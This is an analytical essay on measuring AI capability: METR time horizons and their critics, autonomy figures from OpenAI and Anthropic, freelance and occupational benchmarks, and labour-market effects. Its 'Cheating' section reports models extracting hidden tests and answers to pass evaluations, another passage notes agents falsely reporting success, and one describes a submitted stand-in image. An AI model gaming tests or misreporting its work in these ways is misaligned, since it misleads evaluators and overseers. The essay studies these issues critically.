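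In a note published the same month, Kwa answers many of the same criticisms without naming Witkin. He agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, and that the tasks are better defined and need less background knowledge than real work. He says reasonable choices about how to calculate the human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the tasks by about 25%. But he stands by the long-run trend, which he considers the paper's most important result.

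Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times. He expected that uncertainty to be enormous, but ErnestScribbler calculated the random part and found it modest. Witkin's point about recruitment still holds, because no calculation of this kind can correct for an unrepresentative group. His argument about pay is weaker. Hourly pay may have slowed people down, but METR's scheme also led some to give up early, and leaving out their attempts makes the human times too short. ErnestScribbler measured the effect of leaving out those attempts, while Witkin doesn't measure the slowdown.

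The more serious disagreement is about the trend. Witkin argues that the errors differ between tasks, because a specialist might finish a supposedly long task in a fraction of the listed time, while a very short task can't get much shorter. In that case, recent models' horizons would be more inflated than older models', and progress would be slower than it looks.

We can estimate the effect from the horizons already given. Suppose METR's early horizons are right, but the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 2.4 hours, a fifth of the published one.

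| Period | Doubling time as published | If Opus 4.6's horizon is 2.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 (7 years) | 5.8 months | 7.0 months |
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 (35 months) | 4.6 months | 6.5 months |

These figures use only the first and last model in each period, so they differ a little from METR's fitted trends. The horizon grew about 20,000-fold over seven years, so even a fivefold error makes a fairly small difference over that period. Kwa makes the same argument about the wide range of task lengths. The error matters more over the shorter period, where it removes most of the apparent speed-up since GPT-4. Kwa passes on a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the acceleration seen in 2025.

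METR's results therefore support rapid exponential growth on tasks like these much better than they support a recent acceleration in that growth, and they support a precise horizon for any one model least of all. One reader of Witkin's article suggested that he predict how much faster a group recruited and paid differently would be, so that METR or someone else could test the prediction. Such an experiment would do more to settle the argument than recalculating the same times again.

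The same reader cited METR's study of other kinds of work, which also found exponential growth. Witkin replied in a comment on Transformer, which published his article, that those benchmarks share the same weaknesses. Many of their human completion times are guesses, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of these benchmarks, so their agreement is less impressive. But the method doesn't always show rapid growth. It showed much slower improvement in Tesla's self-driving software.

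### Training for the test

An AI company could raise its model's time horizon without improving the model much at anything else. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a LessWrong post by shash42, explains how. For most of 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's collection then had only 14 tasks in that range, on topics that were public. If a company trained a model on similar problems and the model solved 10 of the 14 instead of 7, its success rate in the range that mattered most would rise from 50% to 71%. The company might do this without intending to raise the horizon, because it would want its model to be good at cybersecurity and machine learning anyway.

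Keeping tasks secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop companies from training on similar tasks. Kwa thinks a deeper problem is that companies train their models on many exercises that a program can score, and METR's tasks have to be scorable by a program too. To avoid overestimating how well AI does at real work, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the companies do, and Kwa says this is hard. A useful check is to give the model new tasks on topics that METR hasn't announced. If the horizon is much shorter on those, some of the measured ability is specific to the old test.

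### Cheating

METR's reviewers correct the scores of runs in which a model cheated, but the result depends on what they detect and how they count it. This became a serious problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In some runs, the model's preliminary submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it handled such attempts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

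Runs in which the model cheated can bias the time horizon however METR counts them. If METR counts them as successes, the horizon includes tasks the model never did. If it counts them as failures, the horizon may be too short, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. METR can also rerun the task with clearer instructions about what isn't allowed, but the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

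Cheating inflates some models' scores more than others'. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in tests published by the safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan used its own scenarios, so these rates can't be used to correct METR's figures. But with differences this large, a comparison of two companies' models could depend mostly on how well the testers catch cheating.

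### The computing budget

METR's limit on how much text a model can process also affects the measured horizon. With a higher limit, a model can test its program, find a fault and try again, so its horizon partly depends on how much the testers will spend. *METR Time Horizons* cites Toby Ord's argument that extra computing power during runs drove much of the recent growth in horizons. If he is right, the newer models really can do the longer tasks, but the trend may slow when computing budgets stop growing.

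Cost also affects what a horizon means for an employer. At the $50–100 an hour that METR paid before bonuses, a 12-hour task costs $600–1,200 in human work. If an AI attempt costs $400 and half of the attempts succeed, the employer pays $800 on average for each usable result, plus the cost of checking which results are usable. An AI with a 12-hour horizon might then save the employer nothing on such a task.

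Testers can run each model at several spending limits to see how much of an improvement comes from the model and how much from a bigger budget. If the time horizon is still rising at the highest limit, the published figure understates what the model can do. If a new model beats an old one only when it gets ten times the budget, much of the gain comes from the extra spending.

### A checklist for a new horizon figure

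1. **Version:** Compare the figure only with others from the same collection of tasks. For METR's results from before March 3, 2026, look up the corrected value.
2. **Interval:** Read both ends. If the upper end is longer than the longest task, treat that end as unknown.
3. **Long tasks:** Find out how many tasks are near or above the horizon, and for how many of them somebody timed people. Be wary if there are fewer than about 20.
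4. **Curve:** See whether another reasonable curve gives a similar answer. The 80% horizon needs this check even more than the 50% one.
5. **Secret tasks:** Look for a result without the public tasks. A large drop may come from training on them or from a few tasks that suit the model, and both are reasons to distrust the exact figure.
6. **Cheating:** Ask how many runs the testers flagged, and what the horizon would be if they counted those runs the other way.
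7. **Budget:** Compare the cost of an attempt with the cost of a person doing the task, and with the budget that earlier models had.
8. **Size of the lead:** Ignore a lead of 10% or 20% over the previous best model. Even a doubling is stronger evidence if a second set of tasks shows it too.
9. **Human comparison:** Check who did the tasks and how well they knew the work.

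## Measuring autonomy on real and open-ended work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. In most jobs, someone has to decide what the task is, notice when it has changed and judge whether the result is good enough. Forecasting when AI will do such work alone requires evidence about autonomy, the degree to which an AI completes work without a person's help or correction. People use the word for at least three abilities, and an AI can have one without the others.

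### Three meanings of autonomy

Most published figures on autonomy are based on the share of assigned tasks that an AI completes without human intervention. Researchers usually group the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. A time horizon summarises these results.

Choosing what to do next is a different ability, which in a research laboratory includes picking the question, dropping an unpromising experiment, and noticing that a surprising result matters more than the original plan. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the text produced by the company's coding agents into kinds of research work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. Measuring by amount of text probably understates the agents' influence, because an agent can abandon a program of thousands of lines in one sentence.

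Asking where the ideas came from is more direct. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes OpenAI's interviews with its researchers for a follow-up in November. The researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

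Some people also call an AI autonomous if it can work for a long time without correction. This ability doesn't require making choices, since a program may monitor a server for a year without making any. The natural way to measure it is to count how often people intervene. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed.

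Running time is a poor substitute for that count. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. But more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, so the total doesn't show how long any one agent worked on its own. The total also includes time when agents were stuck. OpenAI's figure for August was 3.1 workdays of running time for each day of human labour. Fortune's introduction to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) described this as agents doing three days' work for every one that researchers do, which treats running time as output.

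Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI points out that this differs from OpenAI's measure, which is success on delegated tasks. Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Readers therefore can't use the 26% to judge whether Anthropic's agents are more or less autonomous than OpenAI's.

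### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's update of November 20, 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers both tasks that a program can check and tasks that need judgement. METR estimates that some of the checkable tasks would take people far longer than anything in its original collection. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that leading models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. The original study found a doubling time of seven months.

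These figures roughly fit METR's earlier results. At the new rate, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours would have grown to 46 hours in the seven months before Astra came out, which is close to a work week of about 40 hours. The comparison is only approximate because METR changed the tasks in between.

Measuring how long people need for such tasks is expensive. At the $50–100 an hour that METR used to pay, excluding bonuses, having three people work 40 hours each on a single task would cost $6,000–12,000. METR had already relied on estimates for most of its longest tasks. If the new estimates are as rough as the old ones, a task listed at 40 hours might take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

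A consistent error would matter more. If METR's time estimates for the new long tasks were double the true values and its older times were right, Astra's horizon would be 20 hours, and the doubling time since Opus 4.6 would be nine and a half months instead of four. The longer trend would change much less, as in earlier checks of METR's data.

The tasks that need judgement are included because AI companies have improved their models fastest where a program can check the answer. They use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works well for coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when someone chooses a new research direction.

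In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs against a bar of whether METR's staff would find them useful. A year earlier, the best models were "clearly below the bar". METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", but Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed test useful. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "borderline" means that a design nearly met the bar or met it only in some respects. A forecaster can reasonably treat this as a clear improvement that has not yet produced a test METR would use.

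The bar reflects what a specialist organisation wants rather than a human baseline, and many competent engineers might also fail to reach it. To compare AI with people, METR would have to ask people to design tests under the same conditions, then score both sets without knowing who wrote which.

METR compared models with people at scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse. No program can check such scores, so the standard has to come from human judgement. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

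The labels "clearly below" and "borderline above" have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

METR's other tests in 2026 gave similar results. In June, METR observed Claude Mythos 5 choosing poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. METR (2026) then judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those whose results can be checked quickly and automatically. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and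 on a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. It thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### Passing the tests without being usable

An AI's work can fall short even on a task that a program can score. METR's results page, last updated in May 2026, describes follow-up research in which AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

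A program's tests usually check whether it now behaves correctly, but they may not check whether the next engineer can understand the code, or whether the author copied the same 50 lines into three places. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (April 2026) reported that maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, rejected half of the code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real requests to open-source projects. They rejected the changes for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

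Stricter scoring can shorten a time horizon a lot. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, like the one in the earlier example. If maintainers rejected a quarter of its passing work at every task length, it would need to pass the tests 67% of the time to produce usable work 50% of the time. By METR's formula, it reaches that pass rate on tasks of 3 hours and 47 minutes, which would be its new 50% horizon. If maintainers rejected half, it would produce usable work less than 50% of the time at every length, so it would have no 50% horizon.

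Those calculations understate how useful the AI is. Maintainers also reject code written by people, so a fair test would have them review both kinds without knowing who wrote which. A rejected change can also be useful, since an engineer may be able to fix it in a few minutes. An employer needs to know how long the checking and fixing take as well as how often the AI succeeds.

Both findings are about models from early 2026 or before. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the progress on designing tests suggests they have also improved at some work that only experts can judge. The share that maintainers would reject may therefore be lower now, but OpenAI's researchers were still complaining about "AI slop" in November.

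Agents can also achieve results far beyond the measured horizon when their work can be scored automatically. Cotra noted in March 2026 that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had ported a very large game to another system. Such projects would take people weeks or months, while the longest published horizon was about 12 hours. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected. She stresses that the tasks were very well specified. A compiler, for example, has to follow a published standard, and an agent can test it on thousands of existing programs. How precisely a task is specified may matter as much as its length.

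### What OpenAI's researchers give to agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on work that people needed done anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November follow-up, estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks with nobody stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

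The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. For October, OpenAI reported a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that runs models for users. Both are technical jobs in the same company, so a single horizon for "AI research" would not describe either well.

OpenAI described its method in September. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions with coding agents, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Its chart of success rates omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

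These rules probably overstate the agents' success. Leaving out cases with unclear outcomes may raise the success rate, because AI does best on work with a clear outcome. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they have little reason to give an agent a task they expect it to fail. The classifier might also count a failed task as a success because the agent wrongly reported that it succeeded.

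The growth is also uncertain because, as OpenAI warns, the mix of tasks changed between March and October. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, the rates would rise even with the same model. But researchers may also have given agents harder tasks, in which case the rates would understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving an old model a sample of October's tasks.

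The rule about whether an agent can receive help matters as much as the choice of tasks. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, the 35% completed unaided would be less than half of all successes, so the total success rate would be above 70%. An employer with someone available to answer an agent's questions would care about the total rate, while a forecaster asking when that person becomes unnecessary needs the unaided rate.

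In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because OpenAI's description gives no success rate and allows human direction. Someone who had bet on an intern that could work alone for a few days could reasonably dispute the claim.

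### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on tasks in METR's original collection. Naam argues that the gap is so large that the well-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He compares 80% horizons and uses benchmark scores to estimate what METR would have measured for the models in use at OpenAI and Google. These estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The Google data come from the Gemini 4 model card. The corresponding ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114.

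Naam gets even larger ratios when he uses the best model that existed on September 1, 2026. The benchmarks imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for that model, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts predict.

OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check. In October the odds of success were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, on tasks of two to four hours, and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, on tasks about twice as long. Fitting METR's formula to these two points gives a slope of 0.66. The table shows the resulting horizons, assuming that every task in a group has a length in the middle of that group's range.

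| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and grew slowly, as he says, but the 50% horizon more than doubled in the same seven months. His conclusion that growth was slow therefore depends on the success rate he chose.

The 80% horizon also depends on extrapolation, at least in this calculation, because it is far shorter than the two-hour tasks in the data. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, 1.5 times as long. The 50% horizon would have changed by only a few minutes.

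One of three objections Naam answers in an addendum is that he uses the wrong index. He converts his benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, and the conversion could be far off. METR's update provides a partial check. If Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as was typical in the original study, the 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours, which is close to that range and supports Naam's comparison of the same models. His 26.7 hours looks about three or four times too long, unless another company's model was well ahead of Astra.

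One objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google miss the best AI. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress at Anthropic looks faster once the charts include its unreleased models. Outsiders can't check how those models do on real work, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment and hasn't published figures like OpenAI's. But a lead at Anthropic can't explain the 33-fold gap, which is between how OpenAI's own models do on benchmarks and how they do at work. Such a lead could help explain why the gap grows to 133-fold when Naam switches to the best model from any company.

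The remaining objection is that some of the researchers' tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its collection. Even a modest number of them affects the 80% horizon. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, a perfect AI would succeed exactly 80% of the time, and any weaker AI would have no 80% horizon.

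Suppose 15% of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible. Agents would then have completed 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks in October and 41% of the longer ones. The 80% horizon would double to about 34 minutes, and the 50% horizon would rise to three and a half hours. This could explain a factor of two, far less than 33. An employer may not want to exclude these tasks, since recognising that a request can't be met is part of most jobs.

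More of the gap could come from whose time each organization uses. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI groups tasks by how long "a human" would take, which could mean a researcher who knows the company's code well. If newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as they did in METR's small experiment with its own software, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 2 hours and 13 minutes would take a newcomer between 11 and 40 hours, and the upper end of that range matches Astra's horizon on METR's tasks.

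So the 50% horizons, which differ by a factor of about 18, might reflect similar abilities measured in different units. This is unproven, because METR's experiment covered only a few requests and OpenAI may have had a less experienced person in mind. OpenAI could test it by timing outsiders on a sample of its researchers' tasks.

Naam's practical warning holds either way. A manager who reads that AI can do a week's work, and gives an agent a task that would take an experienced employee a week, should expect it to fail much more than half the time. OpenAI's data suggest that agents working without help are reliable only on tasks an insider could finish in well under an hour. But Naam's claim that the charts are wrong goes too far, since METR has long warned that its tasks are tidier than real work. The evidence that AI is improving slowly at real work is also weak. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's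 tasks doubled in about five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast, and the changing mix of tasks could explain the difference.

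## Measuring whether AI replaces paid work

An agent can complete a researcher's task without replacing anyone, because the researcher may do more research. Economic substitution, in which AI replaces paid human work, shows up in stages. Tests show whether AI can do work that people pay for, and usage data show whether people give it that work. Labour statistics can then show whether employers need fewer people, and growth figures can show whether the economy produces more. Labour statistics and growth figures are closer to what a labour ministry cares about, but changes in them appear later and have more possible causes.

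### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI on work that people had already done for money. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, including product animations, architectural plans, games and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the work, and the freelancer's result. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

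An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its result with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass by majority. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were basic, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

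The table gives the highest scores since then. The last two come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

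With 240 projects, chance alone could move the latest score by about six percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the rise.

Better set-ups explain some of the increase. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each result, and the first kept revising it until the second approved the result or the work reached its spending limit.

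Better models probably account for most of the increase. Claude Opus 4.5 passed only about 4% of projects, even after an earlier upgrade gave agents more time and software. With the mid-2026 tools, GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and Fable 5 passed 15.8%, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because its developer charges more. Rerunning Manus or another 2025 agent with the newer tools would show how much the tools contributed.

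A pass mark can make gradual improvement look sudden, and this may explain the jump from Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9% in September, to Fable 5.2. Mazeika and colleagues had judges compare AI results with one another and found steady gains even among models that failed nearly every project. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found broad, continuous improvement, using more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on over 6,000 text tasks. Before Fable 5.2 came out, AI work on many of the freelance projects may have been just below the pass mark.

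The index's projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to a client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management, and work whose results take time to appear. An AI could pass every project and still be unable to hold many remote jobs. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, therefore goes too far in saying that the index's trend "directly captures" how fast the automation of remote work is advancing. These gaps also affect the ministry's milestone, because its fallback rule uses a score of 50% on the index. Fable 5.2 is only 21 projects short of that score.

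The index also doesn't produce a time horizon, because up to mid-2026 models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art in minutes where a person would need hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

Human judges make the index expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. The judge's pass rate was about right for the older models used to calibrate it, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this, and AI is still weak at that kind of checking.

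### Tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests AI on tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's result with a professional's without being told which is which.

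In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the 220 public tasks. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Two equally good professionals would each match or beat the other a little more than half the time, depending on the number of ties. GPT-5.5 therefore did better than the professionals on these tasks, but it passed only 6.3% of the freelance projects.

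Both benchmarks require AI to do at least as well as a professional, so a difference in standards explains little of this gap. Brand and Burnham point to differences in the kind of work. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as documents or spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are mostly visual or audio work. Those projects also take about four times as long and involve many small details. A client had already paid for most of them, whereas GDPval's tasks were written for the test.

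GDPval's tasks are also clearer than much office work. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the tasks required. Experts judged about 3% of its failures to be catastrophic, meaning that someone who used the result could have insulted a customer or given a wrong diagnosis. Although such mistakes are rare, an employer who wants to catch them has to check all of the model's work.

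Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI, runs its own version of GDPval on the newest models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares models with one another, so the ratings don't show how often AI beats people. In the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,866 points and Fable 5.2 has 1,830, each with a margin of about 26. That difference means judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 55% of the time. But on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Opus 5.5.

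A new model can do worse than its predecessor on one kind of paid work while doing better on another. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the GDPval tasks but about 90 points above it on projects that last several weeks. Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have scored lower because it did less work on each task.

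Epoch AI has run a test closer to a real job, using tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models earned 65% of the available marks on average. A report can earn most of its marks and still be unusable, so this score doesn't show what share of the tasks the models completed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested in November met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One organisation's work is a small sample, but these tasks require models to find information that GDPval's instructions would have included.

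### When handing over a task saves money

An employer doesn't gain much from AI that is usually right if finding its mistakes takes too long. Patwardhan and colleagues work this out for someone who gives a task to AI, checks the result, and does the task again personally if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the AI takes, R is the time to check its result, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time the person would take to do the task alone. For the public GDPval tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, which makes M about 4.5 minutes, and w was 39%. If the person tries GPT-5 first and does the task alone when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone.

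By this formula, AI saves time only if its work is usable at least 28% of the time. GPT-4o's work was usable 12.5% of the time, so it slowed people down even though it was 327 times as fast as they were. A model can therefore improve a lot on a benchmark without giving employers a reason to use it, and then become worth using after a modest further improvement. At GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9%, with the other numbers unchanged, a person would work 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI. Even perfect work would only make them 3.6 times as fast, because they would still spend 109 minutes checking it.

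The calculation somewhat understates AI's value because people get quicker at checking its work and can often repair a bad result instead of starting again. Managers also check work by human employees. But the calculation leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that nobody catches, which works in AI's favor.

Mazeika and colleagues measure cost with "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the price of the whole set of projects. It counts each project at the price of the cheapest acceptable result, whether from a person or an AI. Suppose freelancers would do two projects for $200 and $1,000, and AI completes the first for $50 but fails the second. The price of the set falls from $1,200 to $1,050, so autoflation is 12.5% although the automation rate is 50%. In the first results, Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total price.

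Autoflation counts failed attempts as free, but a client would have to pay for them. If every attempt used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each accepted project would cost about $950 in attempts at a 15.8% success rate, or about $360 at 41.3%, compared with $200 for the median freelance project. The client would still save money on large projects and on kinds of work where AI rarely fails.

### What people hand over

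Usage data can show whether people delegate whole tasks or only ask for help with them. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts a sample of conversations with Claude by type of work and by how people use Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the person hands over the task, and as augmentation if the person works through it with Claude, uses Claude to learn, or asks Claude to check their own work. In the September 2025 report, the share of conversations in which people gave an instruction and left Claude to complete the task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that had connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use was automation, compared with about half among people using the Claude app.

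The difference partly reflects how each group reaches Claude. For example, a company's program for sorting incoming invoices runs without anyone chatting with Claude. The figures also cover only Claude's users and are over a year old, which is a long time in this field. A later report could find that people delegate more, or that new users use Claude differently.

Delegating a task to AI doesn't necessarily replace paid work. A shop owner who asks for a poster may never have hired a designer, and a manager who delegates a summary may spend the time saved on other work. The index counts conversations, so a request to rewrite an email can count as much as a week of accounting. It is hard to estimate from these counts how many hours of paid work AI replaces without also finding out who would otherwise have done the work.

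The same 2025 report found that businesses used Claude most for tasks that were relatively expensive to run, and that price had only a weak effect on how much they used it. These findings may understate how much price matters relative to ability, since the data would include few of the tasks that businesses didn't automate because Claude was too expensive or checking its work took too long.

Upwork's records are a useful counterpart to the Remote Labor Index because they come from the same marketplace. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), the company and Upwork found that demand was shifting between services and that clients were combining skills in new ways. AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. These findings are consistent with clients buying less of the work AI does well and more of the work they need people for. They don't show that freelancers as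 a group are earning more, because AI-related projects are only part of the market.

### Missing jobs

Most people take replacement to mean job losses, but public statistics on job losses don't show the cause. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts in the first half of 2026 to AI. Some of these cuts might have happened anyway, because a company may prefer to blame AI when the real reason is falling sales. The count also leaves out companies that give no reason and those that stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

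Hiring may matter more than layoffs, because a company can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Companies don't announce the jobs they never create, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, for example by comparing current employment with the trend before the pandemic.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. In a group of 50 million jobs, for example, assuming growth of 0.7% a year instead of 1% would lower the estimate of missing jobs by about half a million over three and a half years. The years before the pandemic may also be a poor guide to the years after it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

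Timing can help identify the cause. AI probably didn't directly replace many white-collar workers in 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and even in October 2025 the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects. AI may have helped people get more done before it could replace them, and some employers may have held off hiring because they expected AI to replace workers. AI's share of any shortfall could well be larger for 2026, when the models were much better, so yearly estimates would be more useful than a single total.

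Employment figures can hide job losses even in call centres, where the effect should be clearer because chatbots do much of the same work. If a call centre worker moves to a shop job at lower pay, the unemployment rate doesn't change. Total employment at a country's outsourcing firms may also keep rising while call centres shrink, because firms that do accounting or medical records are growing.

When call centre employment falls, AI may not be the cause. Companies in rich countries may be moving jobs to places such as the Philippines to save money, as they did before chatbots. American call centres would then lose jobs even if AI had replaced no one, and call centres in the Philippines could keep growing even if AI took over some of their work.

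*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI raised productivity in customer support, especially among less experienced staff. If each call centre worker can handle 20% more calls, a company needs fewer people for the same number of calls. But if lower prices bring it 30% more calls, it needs more people than before. The same technology can therefore lead to job cuts in one country and hiring in another.

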